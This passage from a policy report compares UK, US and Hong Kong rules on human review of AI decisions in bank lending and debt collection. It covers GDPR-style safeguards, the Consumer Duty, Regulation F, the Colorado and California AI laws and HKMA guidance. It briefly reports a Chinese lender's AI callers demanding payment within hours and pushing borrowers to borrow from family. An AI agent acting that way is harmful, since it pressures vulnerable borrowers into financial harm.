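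The ICO gives an account freeze as an example of a decision that can be significant. If software freezes an account and an officer confirms the freeze two hours later, the draft still treats the first decision as automated, so the bank has to be ready to explain it. That is awkward when the bank suspects money laundering and the law restricts what it may tell the customer. The Act gives the police and other law enforcement bodies an exception for such cases, provided a person promptly reconsiders the decision, but Article 22C has no matching exception for banks. A bank can reduce the problem by having an investigator approve any freeze over suspected laundering, since the decision is then no longer solely automated.

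The draft is less clear about fixed rules. The ICO does not count it as a decision when a system applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A bank would be unwise to rely on this exception for a refusal or a freeze. It might argue that the exception covers a rule refusing a payment pause to anyone who has had one in the past year, but that rule uses the borrower's own history to decide something important to her, while the shop's rule isn't about the customer. A reading that exempted such rules would also exempt a system like Bank of America's fraud filter, which consisted of a few simple flags and was one of the most harmful systems in this field.

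The same decision can also affect some customers much more than others. Moving a due date by two days is trivial for most people, but it can make someone with no savings miss rent. The ICO expects a bank to apply the safeguards to all customers unless it can reliably tell these groups apart.

### What a refused borrower can ask for

According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a bank should tell the customer, along with an automated decision, what the system decided, which factors counted and how to challenge the result. A general privacy notice is not enough. For a loan decision, the explanation might cover the data used, the period it came from and the risks the system identified.

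If the customer asks for a person to review the decision, the reviewer should see the original facts and any new evidence she provides. The bank must respond without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. A month is too long for someone who can't access her wages, so a bank that freezes accounts automatically should have someone available to review a freeze the same day. The bank should also recognize when a customer is challenging an automated decision, because UK banks generally have eight weeks to give a final response to an ordinary complaint, and a challenge that ends up in the complaints queue could miss the shorter deadline.

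The change in the law can save a bank a lot of work. If an agent refuses 1,000 payment plans a month and a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing every refusal in advance takes 250 hours a month. If only 8% of borrowers challenge the refusal, reviewing just those cases takes 20 hours. But if 100 of the refusals are wrong and the borrowers affected are no more likely than others to challenge them, a reviewer sees only about eight of the 100.

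The ICO wants banks to track how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge, since frequent changes may indicate a system fault. If customers challenged 80 of 1,000 refusals and reviewers overturned 40, the bank would have good reason to recheck the 920 unchallenged refusals. A low rate would offer only limited reassurance, because people who were wrongly refused may not have challenged the decision.

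### Several small decisions, one outcome

An AI agent may reach a refusal through several steps. It might estimate the borrower's income from her messages, classify her as able to pay, remove the longer repayment plans from the list and then ask an officer to approve one of the two that remain. The officer has a real choice between those two, but the software has already ruled out the plan the borrower needed.

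The ICO's call for evidence on AI agents, opened in October 2026, addressed this problem. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organizations to assess the whole workflow, and human input at one point will not necessarily count as meaningful involvement. The officer in this example would need to see the income estimate, the messages it came from and the plans the agent had removed.

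The ICO also suggested that each agent should have a registered owner, a set purpose and set permissions, with logs that let the organization reconstruct what happened. An agent may not freely reuse information from one task in another. If a borrower tells the bank's budgeting assistant about a gift from her mother, the collections agent can't simply treat it as money available for the arrears. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in an ICO press release that an agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance. These are the ICO's current expectations, and it plans to use the responses in its guidance and the statutory code.

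### Customers in arrears

Data protection law lets a borrower challenge a decision, while the FCA's consumer credit rules govern how the lender treats her. Those rules bind the lender but do not specify whether a person or a system must make the decision. The lender must treat a customer in arrears with forbearance and due consideration. It must not pressure her to pay within an unreasonably short time or to borrow more to raise the money. It must also suspend collection if she disputes the debt on grounds that may be valid.

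A UK bank could hardly let its AI callers ask for payment within two hours and suggest borrowing from family and friends, as the Chinese lender's did. A bank can block such requests in code. Recognizing a dispute is harder, because a borrower may write "I thought this was sorted in March" instead of "I dispute this debt". If the agent misses the dispute and sends another demand, the bank may be in breach. The bank should set the agent to pause collection at any sign of a dispute and let an officer decide whether to resume.

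The law sometimes requires approval from outside the bank for a repossession. If our borrower has her car on hire purchase and has paid at least a third of the total price, the lender generally needs a court order to take it back without her consent. A judge can consider her circumstances before she loses the car. But the case may not reach the judge until the agent has offered her nothing for months, so the court is a poor substitute for an early review.

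### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, is a set of binding FCA rules that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, communicate in a way customers can understand and give them the support they need. They must also monitor the outcomes customers get. The FCA's guidance on the Duty helps firms interpret these rules but is not itself binding.

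The Duty also applies when an agent never mentions a payment pause, even if the borrower then has no decision to contest under Article 22C. The bank has to consider whether such borrowers are getting suitable help. It should compare the borrowers who qualified for a pause with those who got one, and look separately at people who are ill or not fluent in English. An agent can score well on politeness and speed and still fail to give pauses to many borrowers who qualify.

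The Duty does not give customers the right to sue for a breach, but they can complain to the bank and then take their case for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. They have no such route if a general-purpose chatbot gives them bad advice. Mills found that about 26% of UK adults trust such tools for financial advice, with limited awareness that the formal routes to redress don't apply. Debt advice is also one of the areas where people are most open to letting AI decide for them, so some borrowers may bring a repayment offer that their own AI drafted. The bank still has to check whether they can afford it.

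General consumer law also prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, and a false promise from software can mislead a customer just as one from an employee can. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces this law across the economy, has issued guidance on customer-facing agents. The CMA can fine firms that break the law, though the guidance itself adds no new rules. If a bank's agent wrongly tells a borrower that skipping an instalment is free, the bank should honor the answer and find out how many others received it.

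### The manager who answers for the agent

Under the Senior Managers Regime, firms assign responsibility for key business areas to named managers, whom the FCA approves. A formal statement lists each manager's responsibilities. The regulator can penalize a manager personally if the bank breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, so a mistake by an AI agent does not automatically make her liable.

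For an AI collections agent, reasonable steps would probably include testing it on hardship cases before launch, limiting what it can offer, reading the error reports and acting if the errors get worse. Wells Fargo did not notice until 2018 that its fix for the mortgage tool had failed, which shows why the last step matters. Under the UK regime, the regulator could ask the responsible manager why she had not checked.

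The named manager remains responsible even if the bank buys the agent from a supplier. In 2018, many TSB customers had trouble using their accounts after the bank's failed move to a new computer system built by a supplier in the same corporate group. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety and soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the supplier properly. That case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts a supplier's word that a new model is ready would be taking a similar risk.

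### When the supplier fails

The operational resilience rules require banks to identify their important services and decide how long each can be down before customers suffer intolerable harm. Banks must then map what each service depends on, test severe but plausible failures and stay within the limits they set. The rules are binding, but each bank chooses its own services and limits. For example, a bank might decide that borrowers must always be able to make a payment and reach someone about a repossession within a day.

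Suppose 2,000 borrowers a day contact the collections agent and its supplier goes down for three days. If each borrower takes an employee 12 minutes, the bank needs 400 hours of work a day, or about 67 people each spending six hours on the phone. A bank that has kept ten people can help 300 borrowers a day. The bank could switch to another supplier's model, but that model may treat the same request differently, so the bank has to test the backup as thoroughly as the original.

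One bank can't solve the whole problem, because many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Besides shared outages, Mills describes a less visible risk that firms with similar models will withdraw services from the same group of customers. If a widely used model misjudges irregular incomes, a delivery driver's bank, card company and car lender could all refuse her a payment plan. Each lender might see a few odd refusals and miss the pattern.

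The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The FCA and the Bank of England's regulators then oversee the services it provides to the sector. Banks that use a designated supplier still have to prepare for its failure.

### Where Mills expects the rules to strain

Mills judged how well each set of rules would work as autonomy rises. His findings on the three most relevant to a collections agent are:

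| Rules | L1 and L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Work well | Work well, but people may need to challenge the AI effectively | Oversight gets harder | Under pressure, because meaningful human control is hard to prove |
| Consumer Duty | Work well | Work well, with some questions about fair value | Customers' consent and understanding get harder to prove | Under pressure, because the outcomes of continuous decisions are hard to prove |
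| Operational resilience | Already more complex, because firms rely on few suppliers | Shared models may create shared errors | Under pressure, because one failure may hit several firms | Failures may spread across the system |

At L5 it is still clear which manager is responsible, but she may struggle to exercise that responsibility. Mills points to opaque systems and to model drift, in which a model's performance changes as the conditions around it change. If an agent slowly becomes stricter with self-employed borrowers, the manager may be unable to say when this began or why.

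The Consumer Duty is harder to apply to an L5 agent because the agent can make thousands of small decisions. It might choose the hour, tone and wording of every message to a borrower for six months. Each message could be acceptable by itself, but together they could push her to pay the loan before her rent, and she may be harmed before she notices. The bank would have to review the whole series of messages and what happened to her finances to detect the problem.

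Mills based these judgments on 140 written submissions, other research and discussions with firms and regulators. They are informed forecasts, not results from tests of how the rules perform. His favorable verdict on L3 also assumes that a person makes the decisions. If the agent leads and only asks for guidance, the same problems could start at L3. Even when a person decides, the rules work as intended only if people challenge the AI, and the lending experiments showed that people often do this poorly.

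The strain could also ease, since Mills expects that newer models may be easier to explain and that better testing tools may help managers show they took reasonable steps. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes his seven recommendations as priorities for the FCA's board to consider. They include monitoring the move to autonomous models and giving the FCA its own AI tools to spot problems across firms. None of them changes a bank's duties unless the FCA or the government acts on it.

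### How much more should regulators specify?

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait and see" approach to AI, arguing that harm could spread before regulators acted. It worried about opaque credit decisions, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers and the sector's dependence on a few technology companies. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what assurance senior managers need. It also called for AI-specific stress tests and use of the powers over critical third parties.

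Firms that responded to Mills wanted regulators to clarify how the existing rules apply, especially what reasonable steps senior managers should take, but did not ask for changes to the overall system. Clearer guidance would give them more confidence to use autonomous AI. Mills agreed that the framework was sound and warned against rushing to write rules. More than 20 frontier models had appeared since he began work in late 2025, and a detailed rule written for one generation of models could soon be out of date. But he thought full autonomy was unlikely to fit the current framework or be acceptable to the British public.

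The committee and the firms are closer than they sound, since both wanted guidance on existing rules. They differ more on how urgently it is needed. A bank can keep an agent at L3 until the rules are clearer, though it loses some efficiency. If it goes ahead before then, the borrower bears much of the risk.

Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, and the volume of work supports her. If an agent handles 1,000 cases a day with ten actions each, approving every action would take about 83 hours a day at 30 seconds per action. But most of those actions are harmless, such as looking up a balance. A borrower needs someone to review the action that refuses her a repayment plan or freezes her account, and a bank could do that for a small fraction of the work. Breeden's argument for more sophisticated governance is therefore compatible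 with having a person approve the most serious decisions in advance.

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026 and a statement on AI agents on 24 November. Such publications help firms interpret the rules but do not create new ones. A manager who wants to let an agent refuse payment plans on its own still has to show that she took reasonable steps in her own bank. She should keep the test results, the limits she set and a record of what she did when borrowers' outcomes got worse.

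## United States: explanations and conduct rules in place of a general right to human review

No federal law in the United States gives bank customers a general right to have a person review decisions made by software. Instead, lenders must explain why they refused credit, and debt collectors must follow rules on how often they call and what they say. However, homeowners who fall behind on a mortgage can have different staff check a refusal, and from January 2027 a Colorado law is due to let many other borrowers ask for human review.

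### Reasons for a refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, and requires them to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it has to give the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender could say that her income is too low for the amount she requested, but not just that she did not reach its minimum score.

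The duty limits which models a lender can use, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision. With a simple scorecard, the lender can see where the applicant lost the most points. With a more complex model, it has to estimate how much each piece of data counted, and different methods can produce different reasons. In 2022 the CFPB took the view that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that it cannot give accurate reasons. Under that view, an explanation that a language model writes after the refusal would be hard to defend. But if the lender can establish the real reasons, software can refuse the loan and send the letter at L5.

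If the lender relied on a credit report to refuse credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. The agency has to investigate, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider its decision.

The duty to give reasons mostly ends when a borrower falls into arrears. It applies to "adverse action", and Regulation B's definition excludes steps a lender takes on an account because of a missed payment. Our borrower would have received reasons if the bank had turned down her car loan application, but the bank generally owes her none if its agent refuses her a payment pause after she misses an instalment. She might have a better claim to reasons if she asked for the pause before the payment was due.

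### What the consumer regulator changed

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. Withdrawing guidance cannot repeal a statute or regulation, so lenders still have to explain why they refuse credit.

The CFPB made a bigger change on April 22, 2026, when it published a rule amending Regulation B itself. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule, which took effect on July 21, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special lending programs for disadvantaged groups. It also removes the "effects test" for disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that hurt one group more than another without a good enough business reason.

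The effects test mattered for AI agents because ECOA's ban on discrimination covers collections as well as applications. For example, an agent might grant a payment pause to 60% of borrowers who write fluent English and 45% of those who do not, although their finances are similar. The second group may include many more people of one national origin. Nobody intended the gap, and the agent may never have seen anyone's national origin. Under the old test, a regulator could ask the bank to justify the gap. Under the new rule, the regulator has to look for intentional discrimination, which is much harder to find in a language model.

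In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, objects that the bureau discarded a standard that had been in Regulation B since 1977. The center links the change to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

Lenders still have reasons to test for such gaps. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) advises them to keep testing because borrowers may try to bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA themselves. Courts would have to decide whether ECOA allows these claims. Many state laws still recognize disparate impact, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes, and New Jersey recently adopted its own rules on it.

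### An AI call about a late car payment

When an AI voice agent phones our borrower about her missed instalment, the rules depend first on who is calling. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) mainly covers companies that collect debts owed to someone else, or whose main business is collecting debts. A bank that collects its own loans in its own name is not a debt collector under this law, but if it hands the account to a collection agency, the agency is one. The law also covers the bank if it calls under another name that suggests an outside collector is involved.

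A bank that buys voice software and runs the calls itself probably stays outside the FDCPA. If the supplier takes over the accounts and contacts borrowers on the bank's behalf, the supplier may count as a debt collector. The bank should establish which case applies before the first call, because the answer determines which limits the software needs.

Under Regulation F, which implements the FDCPA, a collector is presumed to break the law if it phones more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or phones again within seven days of speaking to the borrower about it. If an agency's agent speaks to our borrower on a Monday, the agency should normally not phone her about that debt again until the next Monday. The Chinese lender's software phoned almost twice a day, which would be about 14 calls a week. Software can easily count calls, but the count has to include calls by the agency's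 human callers too, because four from the software and four from people would exceed the limit.

The FDCPA also bans harassment, false statements and unfair methods. An agency's agent may not threaten a repossession that nobody plans to carry out, or tell the borrower's colleagues about the debt. If the borrower disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of receiving the required notice about it, the agency must stop collecting until it has sent her verification. None of these rules requires a person to make or listen to the call.

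The bank's own agent is subject to fewer rules, but it still may not deceive the borrower. Federal law prohibits banks from using unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and some states, including California, extend their collection laws to lenders that collect their own debts.

The rules on artificial voices apply to both the bank and the collection agency. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so a company generally needs consent before using one to call a mobile phone. A borrower who gave the bank her number when she applied for a loan has usually consented to calls about the loan. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of this law, so a court could still disagree about AI voices.

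A borrower can withdraw her consent in any reasonable way, including by telling the agent to stop calling. The bank may then have an employee call her. This is the closest federal law comes to a right to refuse a machine caller, though few borrowers are likely to know about it. Borrowers can sue for $500 per call, so if an agent failed to recognize such requests and 1,000 borrowers each got ten more calls, the bank could owe $5 million.

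| Rule | Bank collecting its own loan | Outside collection agency |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation F's limit on calls | Usually no | Yes |
| Ban on deceptive practices | Yes | Yes |
| Consent for an AI voice on a mobile phone | Yes | Yes |
| Approval of the call by a person | No | No |

### Mortgage borrowers can appeal

Homeowners have much stronger rights. Under federal mortgage-servicing rules that took effect in 2014, the company that handles the payments must try to make live contact with a borrower by the 36th day after she misses a payment. By the 45th day, it must assign her staff she can reach by phone who can explain what help is available and how to apply.

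A borrower who completes an application for help at least 90 days before a foreclosure sale has 14 days to appeal if the company servicing the mortgage refuses a loan modification. Staff who did not make the first decision must review the appeal, and the company must answer within 30 days. Most of these duties do not apply to companies that service 5,000 or fewer mortgages if they or an affiliate own or originated all of them.

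The company must also give specific reasons for refusing a modification. If it refused because it calculated that foreclosure would be worth more, it must tell the borrower which figures it used. At Wells Fargo, borrowers could not dispute an inflated attorneys' fee because they had never seen it. The disclosure rule only partly solves that problem, because few homeowners know what a foreclosure attorney should cost.

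Car loan borrowers have none of these rights, even though their lenders can act faster. In most states, a lender can repossess a car without going to court if it does so peacefully. A bank that lets an AI agent decide requests for payment pauses could voluntarily copy the mortgage rules by giving borrowers a named contact and having a second reviewer check every refusal that could lead to repossession.

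### Model-risk guidance leaves out agents

Bank supervisors look at whether a bank controls its software, which can protect customers who never complain. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from a wrong or misused model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks should develop, test and monitor models, including those they buy.

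The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. Roughly, it divides bank software like this:

| Software | Within the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| Statistical credit score | Yes |
| Statistical model that flags possible money laundering | Yes |
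| Fraud filter with a few fixed flags, like Bank of America's | Probably not |
| Collections agent built on a language model | No |

The boundary is awkward for a bank that combines these tools. An agent might read a borrower's messages, record her income and pass it to a statistical model that estimates what she can afford. The guidance applies to the model but not to the agent, even if the agent recorded the wrong income.

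Even where the guidance applies, it is not binding. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative and agentic AI are still subject to the risk-management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. An examiner could therefore object if a bank could not say what its collections agent had promised borrowers. But banks have no specific standard for how much to test an agent before raising it from L4 to L5. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that bankers have to resolve many of the concerns about agents for themselves. The agencies said in April that they planned to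 seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

In the meantime, a bank could sensibly apply the guidance to its agents anyway, because testing before launch, monitoring afterwards and checking suppliers are as useful for an agent as for a credit score. The bank would also have to run the same request repeatedly.

### California's rule and the bank exception

California's regulations on automated decisions start to apply on January 1, 2027. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial and lending services, but only if software substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that, to count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A bank's system would probably fall outside the rules if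 a loan officer read the borrower's payslips and sometimes disagreed with the software, but it would be covered if the officer only clicked "approve" 200 times a day.

Where the rules apply, a business must either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. This resembles the UK's approach, but most bank borrowers will not benefit. California's underlying privacy law exempts personal financial data that banks hold under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal privacy law. Orrick's *Where is the GLBA Entity-Level Exemption?* (2025) stresses that this exemption covers the data, not the bank. Our borrower's loan file is almost certainly exempt. A shopkeeper who borrows for her business may have more protection, because the federal law covers only products for personal, family or household use.

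### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The 2024 version treated banks and credit unions as compliant if they already followed equivalent federal guidance, but the new law removes that exemption. It also has no general exemption for Gramm-Leach-Bliley data, according to Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*. But it drops several expensive duties, including yearly impact assessments.

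Colorado's AI law covers software that "materially influences" decisions about access to financial or lending services, among other things. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that a system remains covered even if a person reviews each output, as long as the output still affects the decision.

Colorado's final rules, adopted on November 19, name loan servicing and debt collection in their definition of lending services. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), did not, which left it unclear whether the law covered borrowers in arrears. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) advises companies to check their use of AI in repayment arrangements and other help for late payers.

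Suppose a Colorado bank's agent recommends refusing our borrower a payment pause and an officer agrees. The bank would probably have to:

- tell her within 30 days, in plain language, what it decided and what part the software played
- explain how she can correct wrong personal data
- let a person reconsider the decision if she asks, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the result, and look at the original evidence where it is available. The reviewer may not simply default to the software's output. A lender that sends an ECOA notice can use it for the Colorado disclosures if it contains everything the state requires. But ECOA usually requires no notice for a borrower in arrears, so the bank will often have to write a new one for Colorado.

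The term "commercially reasonable" weakens the requirement because the rules let a company weigh the possible harm to the customer against the cost, the technical difficulty and whether it has qualified staff. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence. A bank could perhaps justify declining to review a refused $5 fee waiver, but it would struggle to justify declining a review for a borrower about to lose her car. Having cut the staff who used to do the reviews should not be an acceptable reason.

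The law also excludes low-stakes work such as routing calls, and technology used to prevent fraud or money laundering. If a fraud filter freezes a customer's account, she may therefore have no right to a review under the law, even if she urgently needs one. The law does not clearly help a borrower whose agent never mentions a payment pause, either.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Applies if an employee makes the final decision | No, if the employee's involvement meets the test | Yes, if the software's output affects the result |
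| Access to a person | Opt-out or human appeal | Review on request, where commercially reasonable |
| Treatment of banks | Exempts most data on personal loans | No bank exemption, but leaves out fraud and money-laundering controls |

Enforcement in Colorado may start late because the AI company xAI has sued to block the law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court for an injunction. Under a court order, the state's attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that motion. Borrowers cannot sue under the law themselves. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

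### Proposals for a right to reach a person

None of these rules guarantees that a customer who phones a bank will reach an employee. In August 2024, a year after its report on chatbots, the CFPB announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. It had not proposed the rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. It would require companies to disclose when customers are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a human agent in the US if they ask. The bill was partly meant to protect American jobs, and it would not by itself help a borrower whose problem is the bank's decision.

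### Are the existing rules enough?

Lenders argue that they are already regulated enough. The American Financial Services Association, a trade group for consumer lenders, warned in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) that the state's law could capture routine processes that ECOA, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and Gramm-Leach-Bliley already govern. The American Fintech Council's *AFC Response Regarding the Implementation of Senate Bill 26-189* makes a similar point about its members, which include banks and loan servicers.

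The argument for conduct rules in place of a right to human review is fairly strong for calls to borrowers. A limit of seven calls a week protects every borrower, even those who don't complain, and a bank can build it into its software. A right to human review helps only the borrowers who use it, and reviewers in the lending experiments missed many errors.

Explanations and conduct rules protect borrowers much less in hardship decisions. The duty to give reasons usually ends once a borrower misses a payment, Regulation F does not apply to a bank collecting its own loans, and the CFPB has removed the test for unequal outcomes. A car-loan borrower whose bank wrongly refuses to pause her payments can be left without any of these protections. Lenders can hardly rely on outcome rules as the alternative to human review while regulators are removing those rules.

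The privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay have urged Colorado to adopt stronger rules. At a hearing in October, participants disagreed about how to judge a human review, including whether to look at its quality and independence or at whether the reviewer changed the result, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Quality is the better measure, and a bank can check it by planting known errors among the cases.

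Companies' practical objections deserve more sympathy. AFSA (2026) told Colorado that businesses might have two months or less to build their compliance programs after the rules were settled, and that human review needs qualified staff, training and access to the original evidence. USFN's *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules* warns servicers of defaulted mortgages that review can also cause delays. A homeowner trying to avoid foreclosure may welcome the delay, but a borrower waiting for a payment pause needs a quick answer, so the bank should suspend collection while it reviews her case.

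The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year after publication of the final rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) criticized the state for not publishing an estimate of compliance costs. He also objected that the promise by the attorney general's office to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind it later. As a fallback, he suggested staged deadlines that put the most important duties first, and gave human review as the example. A bank short of trained reviewers could prioritize its own cases in the same way, reviewing refusals that could leave someone without a car or a home before disputes over small fees.

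## Hong Kong and Singapore: human review scaled to risk

Regulators in Hong Kong and Singapore let banks decide how much human review most AI systems need, but expect them to justify the choice. In Hong Kong, new systems that deal with customers get the closest review. In Singapore, the amount of review depends mainly on how much harm a system could do. Neither place gives customers a general right to human intervention like the one in the EU.

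### Hong Kong's circular on new AI systems

On 19 August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, sent them all a circular titled *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It covers customer-facing AI that generates text or other content, such as a chatbot built on a language model. A bank's board and senior managers remain accountable for every decision the AI drives.

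During the "early stage" of deployment, the HKMA expects a "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which a person keeps control of decisions to ensure that the AI's output is accurate and not misleading. The circular does not explicitly require an employee to approve each answer, but the stated purpose of human control suggests prior approval, because an employee who only watches the system and can switch it off cannot ensure that a particular answer is right.

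In the same early stage, customers should be able to opt out of the AI and ask a person to intervene in its decisions, "as far as practicable". If a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should let customers request a review, though the HKMA also accepts other measures with the same effect. At every stage, the bank must tell customers that it uses generative AI, what it uses it for and what the limitations are.

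A borrower whose AI agent never mentions a payment pause could use the opt-out to reach an employee, who might offer her one. The HKMA also encourages banks to use AI to identify vulnerable customers who need more protection. In collections, that could mean flagging borrowers who mention illness or a lost job.

### When does the early stage end?

The circular sets no date, error rate or number of customers that would end the early stage. The phrase could refer to the whole banking sector, since the HKMA said in 2024 that the sector's adoption of generative AI was at an early stage. It could also refer to each new application.

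If the first reading is right, the early stage may already be ending. In 2024, 39% of the banks the HKMA surveyed had adopted generative AI or planned to, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2024). Zhou reports in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* that 90% of Hong Kong financial firms in a 2026 survey had adopted it or planned to. The two surveys covered different kinds of firms, so they give only a rough idea of the growth.

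Agents are at a much earlier stage. In the 2026 survey, 13% of firms had introduced them and another 56% planned to. Firms were prioritising internal work such as identity checks and money-laundering controls, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90% 金融學院：監管培訓為關鍵*. An agent that agrees payment plans with borrowers would still be new in 2027, even if every bank had a chatbot by then. The second reading therefore protects customers better, and a cautious bank would follow it.

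The circular does not specify who decides when the early stage is over. Because the board is accountable, the bank has to make the first judgment, and the HKMA can challenge it later. A bank that relaxes its review too soon is responsible for any resulting failure, even if the software caused it. Raymond Chan, who heads enforcement and anti-money-laundering work at the HKMA, said in early 2026 that the HKMA would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine had caused a failure in its controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

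Prior human control and the opt-out both depend on the same undefined phrase, so a bank could remove them on the same day. Borrowers would then lose the easiest way to reach a person just as officers stopped checking the agent's decisions. It would be safer to end human approval of standard payment plans first and keep the opt-out permanently.

Before launching the agent, a bank should also set the conditions for relaxing review, while it has less reason to weaken them. It might require 300 consecutive decisions without a serious error, with a separate count for borrowers who are ill or bereaved. The bank should restart both counts when it adopts a new version of the model.

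### Results from the sandbox

The HKMA runs a sandbox with Cyberport, a government-backed technology hub, where banks can test generative AI in controlled conditions. The HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025) introduced a report on the first group of tests. Users rated the AI positively in 86% of cases and found more than 70% of its credit assessments useful, according to Marketing-Interactive. Up to three in ten assessments may therefore not have been useful, which is a good reason to keep a loan officer in charge. The ratings are users' opinions and do not show whether borrowers repaid.

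In the second group, 20 banks and 14 technology companies tested 27 uses. The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking* reports that wealth management chatbots scored above 99 out of 100 for accuracy and relevance, and that a risk-analysis agent cut query times by 95% with full accuracy. These results are encouraging for a chatbot that explains fees, though real customers may ask vaguer questions than testers do. None of these examples involved deciding whether a borrower should get a payment plan.

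The second group also tested "AI against AI", in which one AI system checks another. A second model could check every answer before a customer sees it, which would take too many employees to do by hand. But if both models use the same outdated list of fees, the checker will approve the wrong fee, so a bank would still need people to compare some answers with the correct fees.

Standard Chartered, one of the participants, tested AI that analyzes suspicious transactions and helps staff write reports. Its compliance head for Hong Kong said people with professional judgment still make the final review and decision, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】渣打歡迎「ART」框架的推出，建構安全高效的金融生態圈* (2026).

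### Hong Kong's plans for agents

On 15 October 2026 the HKMA issued new guidance on AI with nine principles, grouped under accountability, resilience and trust. The Standard reports that, under the guidance, banks should have human oversight throughout an AI system's life, so some oversight must continue after the early stage. This could be live supervision or sampling instead of prior approval.

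The guidance replaces the HKMA's 2019 high-level principles on AI. The 2024 circular builds on a separate set of 2019 principles about consumer protection, so its provisions on opting out and early human control appear to still apply.

The HKMA has not yet settled its approach to AI agents. In November it announced a discussion paper on how banks should govern agents and who should be responsible for the agents' actions. The Standard's *HKMA unveils four key areas of fintech initiatives* (2026) reports that the HKMA is asking whether Hong Kong needs a central register of trusted agents or a "know your agent" standard, similar to the identity checks banks run on customers. A related project, SAGE, will look at how to verify an agent's identity and authority, according to The Paypers' *HKMA launches Project SAGE and agentic finance group*. This would matter if a borrower's AI agent accepted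 a payment plan on her behalf, because the bank would need to know that she had authorized it.

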